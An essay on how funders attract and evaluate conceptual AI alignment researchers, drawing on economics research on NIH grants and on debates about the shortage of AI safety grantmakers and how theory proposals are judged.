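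Myers also checked whether the grants changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

In a less encouraging study of similar calls in Sweden, applicants' research moved towards the topic of the call, but the winners' research moved no faster than the losers'. One explanation is that people applied because they were already moving towards the topic. If that was also true of applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, some of the roughly 740 it turned down may be working on alignment anyway.

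Targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers found in the published paper that the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

### A rough price for a mathematician

Suppose a mathematician has $100,000 a year in research grants (an invented figure) and a funder wants her to work on corrigibility. If this is one standard deviation further from her past work than the project she would otherwise choose, Myers's estimate implies that the funder would have to offer $400,000 a year. If the same multiple applies to each further standard deviation, the offer would have to be $1.6 million a year at two and $6.4 million at three. Alternatively, if the $4 million cost of a 30% change rises in proportion, a complete change of subject would cost about $13 million.

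The range is so wide because nobody knows how similar corrigibility research is to a field like geometry. Myers used a measure that counts two biomedical documents as similar if they share topics that are rare elsewhere. By that measure, a geometry paper and a forum post on corrigibility might count as very different, even if both require the same skill at turning a vague idea into a definition.

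Several differences suggest that the true price is lower. Biomedical scientists who change subject often have to replace equipment that can cost more than $100,000 apiece, whereas mathematicians have little equipment to replace. One physicist in Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* said that his change of subject had required no expensive equipment, and that needing it would have been a barrier.

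Myers's figures are also expected values, so an applicant with a one-in-four chance of winning would need to apply for $16 million to expect $4 million. A funder who makes a firm offer needs only the $4 million, which is one advantage of active grantmaking over an open call.

NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted funding calls to fill gaps, so the calls often covered topics that scientists had neglected. Agent foundations may attract researchers more easily, since Open Philanthropy complained that this kind of research was more appealing than tractable.

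Alignment funders also don't need to attract the typical mathematician. Suppose there are 20,000 research mathematicians and one in 500 is already curious enough about alignment to switch for an ordinary salary (again, invented figures). These 40 people could roughly double the number doing conceptual alignment research. An estimate of what it costs to get the average scientist to switch is little help in working out how many such people exist or how to find them.

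However, the lack of job security may raise the price of drawing researchers into conceptual alignment. A biologist who wins a targeted grant keeps her university post, but a mathematician who gives hers up to work on agent foundations will want to know who will pay her in ten years. The Alignment Project drew hundreds of applications without requiring academics to leave their posts.

Money may not be the main thing a newcomer needs. When the particle physicist Abbott moved into neuroscience, he had no grants, students or reputation in the field. He told Physics Today that an established neuroscientist, Marder, had mentored him, and publishing with her gave him credibility. His old funder, the US Department of Energy, kept paying him until he won a neuroscience grant. This is one success story, but the move was possible because his funder let him use existing money for a different purpose.

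Scientists who do move tend to produce weaker work at first. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes research on a "pivot penalty", in which papers do worse the further their authors move from their previous field. This also happened to scientists who switched to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The penalty was the same for younger and older scientists, so reputation was probably not the only cause. The researchers thought the main cause was the difficulty of finding one's way in a new discipline. A funder who judged a geometer's first year of work on corrigibility by its results might therefore give up on her too early.

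### When a budget doubles and then stops growing

Biomedicine had more trainees than permanent posts well before its largest increase in funding. University research grants often pay graduate students to work as assistants, so more research money produces more trainees, whether or not there will be jobs for them. Romer reports what happened to people who trained in the life sciences, where federal support had grown faster than in other sciences.

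| US life scientists | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to finish a doctorate | 6 years (1970) | 8 years (1997) |
| Still in a temporary research post 3–4 years after the doctorate | 6% (1973) | 29% (1995) |
| No permanent full-time science job 5–6 years after the doctorate | 11% (1973) | 39% (1995) |

Between the early 1980s and 1995, funding created more researchers in science and engineering, but not more positions where they could become independent. The number of people working at universities within three years of their doctorates rose from about 17,000 to 23,000, while the number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500.

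The US government doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then kept it roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, treated this as a warning to other sciences. They concluded that the rapid growth and sudden slowdown had seriously disrupted the market for researchers, and had left in place the career problems that were likely to deter young people from science.

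Applications increased both when money was plentiful and when it was scarce. Freeman and Van Reenen explain that when a funder offers more and larger grants, researchers write more proposals. When the funder then offers fewer grants, each researcher submits several proposals to improve their chances. The NIH complained that it could no longer support as many high-quality proposals as before, and that its reviewers had too much to read.

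The number of new grants can fall even when a fund's budget stays flat. For example, a fund that supports 40 four-year grants at a time makes ten new ones each year. If its budget grows by eight grants a year for five years, until it can support 80, it makes 18 new grants in each of the first four years and 26 in the fifth, when the 18 from the first year end. If the budget then stays flat, the fund can make only 18 new grants in the sixth year, because the rest of its money is already committed. With 90 applicants in both the fifth and sixth years, the success rate falls from 29% to 20%. In practice more people would apply in the sixth year, because the earlier grants had paid to train them.

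*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major research grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win a new one. Across the NIH, first-time winners drop out fastest four to five years after the award. The study doesn't compare these scientists with ones who started before the doubling, so we can't tell how many of these failures the slowdown caused.

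More money may also change which projects scientists choose. Another team of economists studied a multi-billion-dollar increase in the NIH's budget and found that it led scientists to publish 14% fewer papers, with fewer citations and less new content. The team thought leading scientists had turned to safer projects. If so, a funder who wants theorists to attempt hard problems can't assume that a bigger budget will encourage them to do so.

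Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding has grown much faster than the NIH's did. If much of the money pays for fellowships and short grants, the field could have many more trained people than permanent posts in 2028. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend smooth growth, with "bridge funding" to carry researchers through sudden changes. Funders could do this for theorists by setting aside part of this year's budget to renew grants later.

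They also argue that funders should prefer a younger researcher to an older one with an equally good proposal, because she will use what she learns for longer. This argument is weaker in alignment, because if very capable AI systems arrive in seven years, a theorist of 30 and one of 55 have about the same number of years of useful work left.

### Applicants just above and just below the line

Economists often measure a grant's effect on careers by comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. If the cut-off is 7.4 out of 10, an applicant who scored 7.41 is probably no better than one who scored 7.39, so any large difference between the two groups' later careers is likely to come from the grant.

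Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) made this comparison in a large academic funding programme. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, applicants just above the threshold later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The winners had more resources for further applications, while some of the losers stopped competing.

A large gap can appear just because losers stop applying. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and anyone who applies again has a 30% chance of getting a grant. If 60 of the winners apply again but only 30 of the losers do, the winners get 18 new grants and the losers get 9. A funder that saw the winners had won twice as many new grants might think it had chosen the better scientists, although both groups were equally good.

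This is some of the most useful evidence from other sciences for critics of alignment funders, because it shows how a rejection can shrink the pool of applicants without changing the number of people able to do the research. But someone who stops applying for grants may still be doing science in a salaried post or on someone else's project.

In the British study *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, grant winners also received more research income afterwards than unsuccessful applicants, but overall their publications and citations were no better. Women who won did have more citations and influence than women who didn't. If the unsuccessful applicants did equally good research with less money, the grants did more to help winners get later funding than to create researchers.

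*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared young scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. But the near-miss scientists who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners.

The less determined scientists may have left, making the rest look better on average, but Wang and colleagues thought this could not explain the whole advantage. Failure may also have taught people something or made them work harder. Even so, rejection wasn't necessarily good for science. If 10% of scientists leave and they were about as able as the others, those who stay have to become 11% more productive to make up for the loss.

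Funders could easily overestimate how often good researchers persist after being rejected for a grant. They are much more likely to meet a rejected applicant who became a successful theorist than one who became a software engineer.

### What happens when grants stop or arrive late

Recent funding cuts in the United States may eventually test this on a much larger scale. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reports that the NIH and the National Science Foundation are awarding about three-quarters of their usual number of grants, and that fewer people are entering graduate programmes. The NIH used to issue as many as 850 calls for particular kinds of research each year. It issued 120 in 2025 and 14 between January and mid-March 2026.

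Graduate entry fell quickly, as critics of alignment funders would expect if newcomers respond to career signals. But it may have fallen because universities offered fewer places, even if as many people as before wanted to be scientists. It is also too early to know whether those who stayed away will enter science when there is more money.

Earlier delays in NIH funding give better evidence on what happens inside a laboratory. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham studied laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. Over about two years around the delay, they cut their monthly spending by more than 20% on average, and by more than 90% at the worst point. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. Laboratories with other grants protected some of these jobs.

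A theorist who lives on one grant has no other research costs to cut if its renewal is three months late. She has to live on her savings or find other work, even if the funder always meant to renew it. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues for some way of smoothing NIH money from year to year, based on research that uses tax records to follow laboratory staff through gaps in funding. Doing the same for a few dozen theorists would cost far less.

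The American cuts may also make scientists easier to recruit. Myers estimated the price of getting scientists to change subject when they could apply for NIH grants on topics of their own choice. A mathematician who has just lost her federal grant gives up less by changing subject, so a funder could recruit her for less than before, or recruit more people for the same amount.

### A field with few posts and no agreed standards

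A grant probably makes more difference to an alignment theorist than to a biomedical scientist. By one estimate, an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million leads to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, apparently because many rejected applicants find money elsewhere. A theorist in agent foundations has few other funders to ask and usually no university salary. If she loses her grant, her research may well stop, so a grant can do more to keep someone in this field than the biomedical results suggest.

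Biomedical grants produced trainees almost automatically because universities already had laboratories, supervisors and doctoral programmes. Agent foundations has so few mentors that the same money would produce trainees more slowly.

The lack of agreed standards makes it harder to know whom a funder is losing. NIH reviewers can at least compare a proposal with thousands of others in a mature science. If reviewers' scores for theory proposals are mostly guesswork, someone well below the cut-off may be as good as someone above it. Some of the best applicants would then be among those who give up after a rejection, and helping people who narrowly missed the cut-off would do little to keep them.

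Someone could check in a few years how many of the 41 applicants whom the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund still work on alignment. But a difference as large as the one Wang and colleagues found would amount to only about four people, which could easily happen by chance. Several funders would have to pool their records to get a clear result.

Funders can already try to keep rejected applicants from leaving. If some good applicants leave because they treat one rejection as final, a funder could tell them how close they came, what would have changed the decision and when to apply again. This would take a grantmaker a few hours per applicant, provided the grantmaker understood the proposal well enough to explain the decision.

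## Is the shortage among the people who judge proposals?

A funder can tell a rejected theorist how close she came only if somebody there understood her proposal. Some people think the real shortage is of grantmakers. In their view, there is enough money and enough capable researchers, but too few grantmakers have time to match the two, and very few of those grantmakers can judge theory.

Suppose a fund can afford 20 theorists and 20 good ones apply, but its only grantmaker has time to investigate eight. The fund makes eight grants and ends the year with money left over. It looks short of good researchers, although 12 applicants above its bar are still waiting to be evaluated.

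Something similar happened at Open Philanthropy in late 2022, when an outsider sent a grantmaker there a list of academics worth approaching for proposals. The grantmaker was interested but was busy full time with applications from people who had lost money in the FTX collapse. Months later, the grantmaker still hadn't contacted several of the academics, though nobody had decided to reject them, and admitted that at least a few should have heard by February. The grantmaker also had a lower opinion of academic research than the outsider did, and thought this had probably made the list seem less urgent.

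### How many grantmakers there are

In September 2023, only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full time on technical AI safety grants. By late 2025, the organization was called Coefficient Giving and its technical team had three grant investigators, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. They were on course to give away over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each.

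Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs brings the number to between 70 and 90. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, lists about 110 staff at 11 funders, but not all of them investigate grants, and many of the digest's figures are best guesses.

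| Funder | AI safety staff, mid-2026 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | 226 | about $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | 89 | about $390,000 |
| Manifund | 1 | 234 | about $26,000 |

Manifund can make so many grants with one staff member because its regranters and other donors choose them. Coefficient Giving's own staff investigate its grants, which gives them a reason to prefer large ones. A grantmaker who directs $47 million in a 2,000-hour year directs about $23,000 an hour. If she spends 20 hours on a theorist who wants $100,000, she could have directed more than $450,000 in that time. A shortage of grantmakers therefore probably hurts theorists who work alone more than it hurts organisations.

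At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw staff reject proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because staff had no time to evaluate them. He worked on AI governance, not theory, and was encouraging readers to become grantmakers. Still, he had just left the organisation, and his account doesn't flatter it.

Coefficient Giving's best evidence that it lacks grantmakers is that its technical team's grants roughly tripled along with its staff. If good applicants had been scarce, the second and third investigators should have found mostly weaker projects. The team, which was hiring at the time, doesn't think they did, but most of the research is too new to judge. The open call also ran that year, so its publicity, as well as the extra staff, may have drawn more applicants.

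### What one grantmaker changed

The case closest to conceptual research is Jake Mendel's. A colleague credited him with more and better grants for theory and interpretability. Mendel chose well among the proposals that arrived, gave applicants advice the colleague couldn't have offered, and thought of projects the colleague wouldn't have.

So the number of good applicants a funder sees depends partly on who is asking for proposals. When Mendel got his offer, he was the only candidate the team was still considering. If he had refused, the team would presumably have received fewer good theory proposals in 2025. Its staff might then have concluded that few people could do such work, even though the researchers would have been just as able.

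The same colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other subjects of similar size because nobody there knew them well. Mendel likewise told readers that if they wished the team would fund something, the team had probably not had time to think about it or couldn't tell good proposals from bad. That could easily describe agent foundations, but Mendel's own record makes this less certain. He had spent most of his time on unusual mathematical ideas, yet he and two others wrote the 2025 call, which set a high bar for research on agency and put agent foundations among the lower priorities. The team may have needed a different kind of theorist, or a theorist may have looked at the subject and found it less promising than its supporters do.

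### Why funders fall back on credentials

In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, plex accused Open Philanthropy of relying too much on signs of merit that outsiders can read, and of missing strange but valuable projects. plex wanted it to hire some of the "very rare people" who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits. plex made a similar complaint about Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academics, saying that good academic credentials don't overlap much with a deep understanding of alignment.

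One grantmaker learned on the job that strangers take much longer to evaluate than people who have recognised credentials or are already known in the community, though relying too much on insiders is probably unhealthy. Hazell points out that a grant may seem obvious to an investigator who has spent months in a subject, but not to the chief executive who has to approve it alongside many other duties. A familiar credential makes it easier for the investigator to persuade the chief executive.

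An invented example shows why a sensible funder might rely on credentials and never find out what it was missing. Suppose 100 theorists apply, ten with good projects and 90 with weak ones. A specialist who reads the proposals approves eight of the good ones and nine of the weak ones. A generalist approves six of the good ones and 36 of the weak ones. Five applicants with good projects and five with weak ones have well-known records, so the funder could instead ignore the proposals and give grants to those ten.

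| How the fund chooses | Good projects funded | Weak projects funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist reads the proposals | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| A generalist reads the proposals | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| It pays everyone with a well-known record | 5 | 5 | 50% |

If the fund requires at least a third of its grants to go to good projects, it shouldn't let the generalist choose. Choosing by credentials would produce a larger share of good grants than relying on the generalist or even the specialist. The fund would be pleased with its results, but it would have rejected half of the good theorists, including all those without a reputation. If it had only the generalist's opinion, it might fund no theory and report that the proposals weren't good enough.

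In most fields, a funder could discover this mistake by watching what rejected applicants later achieve. plex thinks AI safety grantmakers mostly can't, because nobody will know whether the work was enough until very capable AI systems exist, and by then it will be too late to choose differently. The best substitute is to ask people who understand the problem well, but they are scarce and have other work to do.

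Funders sometimes have good reason to ask for a track record. Max Nadeau, who co-wrote the 2025 call, said applications commonly fail because the team hasn't shown any experience with machine learning projects, and he suggested that such applicants find a collaborator or mentor who has some. That advice is sensible for experiments, but it would do little for a theorist whose work needs none, and a funder that applied it to her would be testing for the wrong skill.

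The critic who commented under Mendel's post after three calls with Coefficient Giving is almost certainly plex, since the commenter mentions having written a post critical of nearly all the funders. In the review, plex had called Open Philanthropy's spending relatively inefficient and its record very mixed. In the later comment, plex was milder, describing an organisation that could fund the right work but was mainly short of staff with the right technical understanding. plex guessed that one such grantmaker could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money, and perhaps improve other decisions too.

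The guess depends on the new grantmaker being right. plex's ideal recruit "deeply gets it", meaning they understand and can explain what many of the field's most experienced people believe about the hard parts of alignment. A funder that doubts those beliefs would see such a recruit as an advocate. To choose an expert in theory, the funder has to decide which theorists to trust, which is much of what it wanted the expert's help with.

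### If part-time judges can do it, is it so hard?

The writer Scott Alexander made the main objection in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose recommenders have been in the community for a while but may not have years of experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, judging must be fairly easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, but if judging is really so hard, SFF is probably doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and good organisations still needed money.

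Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, gave several ordinary reasons why a good group might still need money. Another commenter added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser said that many SFF grantees were groups Coefficient Giving was happy to fund generously. He had information that made him pessimistic about some of the others, and he wondered whether SFF's recommenders would have chosen differently with more time.

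His main answer was that the new staff on his team would do a different job, probably spending most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants went to applicants, and such grants take much less time.

Muehlhauser explains why Coefficient Giving wants more staff, but also concedes much of Alexander's point. Part-time judges can apparently handle many applications well enough, so a funder could give them any good applications that are waiting. One reader suggested an easier step, that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why it had not funded particular applicants. SFF would then know which applicants Coefficient Giving had rejected on merit and which it had not yet considered.

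Alexander's choice between easy and hard also leaves out that some proposals are much easier to judge than others. A newcomer to grantmaking can ask about an established organisation's past work, staff and other donors. A lone theorist with an unfamiliar definition may have none of these. plex praised SFF for funding most of the really useful-looking work, but thought its process handled individuals badly, because its recommenders can't easily read dozens of extra applications that need close technical attention. This view is compatible with both sides of the exchange, and the problem with individual applications is what matters for theorists.

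### Are there really too few grantmakers?

Alexander was also puzzled that funders couldn't fill these jobs when so many bright young people wanted to work for such charities. Hazell had told him that the real shortage was of fairly senior people with perhaps six years' experience, though Hazell later said that juniors could do well too. Muehlhauser named four colleagues he had hired around the end of their studies, all of whom directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But each new junior needs a manager, and the organisation has few managers. It also extended its application deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

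Whether there is a shortage of grantmakers depends on the hiring bar, just as whether there is a shortage of researchers depends on the funding bar. Mendel's team planned to lower its hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do slow, widespread harm. He acknowledged that this might be the wrong choice. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. So grantmakers are scarce partly because researchers are. A new full-time grantmaker for theory would probably have to come from the few dozen people who work on it.

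Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers at all. He extrapolated an older estimate to get about 1,400 people working full time on AI safety and assumed there were 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations, which seemed to him a light load. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and never need a grant, and he expected renewals to be quick.

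A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who comments as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low because it should include people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing such people in, cb said, and even a renewal may involve helping a group to plan, hire or become more ambitious. Abramovitch objected that by that standard almost anyone could count as a potential researcher, so there would never be enough grantmakers. He suggested that if funders have plenty of money but few projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to start projects themselves.

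At 28 people per grantmaker, even 73 conceptual researchers, the highest estimate, would need fewer than three grantmakers, and the world's funders could together spare that many. The difficulty is finding two or three who can follow the arguments and whose judgment a funder would trust, and hiring 50 more generalists wouldn't necessarily help with that.

### Would it be so bad to fund weaker proposals?

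A funder with too few people to judge proposals could investigate each one less and fund more of them. One commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this instead of hiring, since its staff seemed to spend a long time forming detailed opinions on each grant. Hazell replied in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

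The best argument for caution is that weak grants can damage a young field as well as waste money. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained that much of a grant's effect comes through the surrounding field. If able people find the existing work amateurish, they stay away, and the field attracts more amateurish work. The manager's example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which has never won much scientific attention or funding. Scientists may have avoided cryonics for other reasons, though, such as doubts that revival is possible.

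The argument is especially strong for a tiny field. Twenty weak researchers would make up about 3% of a field if they joined 600 others, but a third of it if they joined 40 theorists. A mathematician who read a few of the smaller field's forum posts at random would have a good chance of reading one by a weak researcher.

The applicant arguing with the manager thought that people mostly forget weak work and that work which attracts a following is probably not weak. The applicant was more worried that funders would reject unusual ideas. Academic reviewers have more time, more expertise and a finished paper to read, yet they have rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes. A grantmaker who looks briefly at a plan and asks whether others will respect it is even more likely to choose what is fashionable.

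The manager replied that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave extra weight to a proposal that one of them loved. It had made many grants that at least one manager would have refused. The manager also said that many rejected applicants could have proposed a different project that the fund would have liked better, but that helping them find it would take a lot of the managers' time. So the fund was rejecting some capable people because nobody was free to talk to them.

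A high bar keeps weak theory out of the field only if the judge can recognise it. When her scores are close to guesswork, raising the bar reduces the number of grants without much improving their quality. Open Philanthropy's high bar in 2025 may have had this effect.

### Who else could judge theory?

Working theorists could judge proposals part time. When plex sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who might make good grantmakers, many of them didn't want to leave their current work but were interested in regranting. If ten theorists each spent a tenth of the year regranting $500,000, the field would lose as much research time as if one of them became a full-time grantmaker. At $200,000 per person, the ten could support 25 theorists, about a third of the highest estimate of the field's size, and would have roughly two weeks to consider each.

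Manifund's experience suggests some problems with regranting. plex admired the technical judgement of several regranters there, but thought that the best of them made few grants and that an application might never be seen by anyone with a budget. Someone from Manifund agreed that regranters were less active than he would like, and said that they make many of their grants in the last months of the year, as the programme ends. A theorist who applies in March may therefore wait a long time without knowing why. Because the field is so small, regranters would also often be judging friends, rivals or former students.

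A funder that used outside reviewers would still have to make the decision itself. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called part-time reviewers the standard way to remove this kind of bottleneck, but suspected that it might be hard to find AI specialists who were truly independent. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*, Open Philanthropy gave a company $230,000 for interpretability research primarily because an external technical adviser recommended the grant. A recommendation can be enough when the funder already trusts the adviser, but a staff member still has to decide whether to believe someone who reviews an unknown theorist's proposal.

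Written criteria could help too. The head of an AI policy group that several funders had turned down complained that the funders scored applications informally and gave vague reasons. He wanted them to publish the points available for each quality, as public grant programmes do, while staying free to overrule the total. He had an obvious grievance, but his suggestion would at least show how much credentials count. If a theory proposal could earn 30 points for its author's record and 10 for its central idea, applicants and critics could object. A generalist using the criteria would still struggle to judge whether the idea deserves 2 points or 10.

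Panels let people with different views judge the same proposals, but which proposals get funded depends heavily on how the panel combines those views. Suppose a fund requires an average score of 2.5 from five judges. One judge gives a theory proposal 5 and the other four, who don't understand it, give it 1, so it averages 1.8 and fails. A safe experimental project with scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 averages 2.6 and passes. If each judge had her own share of the money, as SFF's recommenders do, the judge who gave the theory proposal 5 could fund it herself. This would help unusual research get funded, including some that should be rejected.

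Lightcone Commons uses SFF's process but aims to make it quicker for applicants and judges and to run it four times a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives 23 October 2026 as the date for Lightcone Commons' first recommendations. More frequent rounds would help a theorist whose savings are running out, but only if at least one judge can understand her work.

Before choosing between these arrangements, a funder could test how much expertise matters by giving the same 20 theory proposals, without names, to two of its staff and to four theorists who disagree about how to approach alignment. If the theorists mostly agreed on which proposals were competent and the staff chose others, the funder would have good reason to let theorists decide. If the theorists agreed with each other no more than with the staff, hiring one would mainly mean backing that person's approach, so the funder would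 do better to split the money among several of them.
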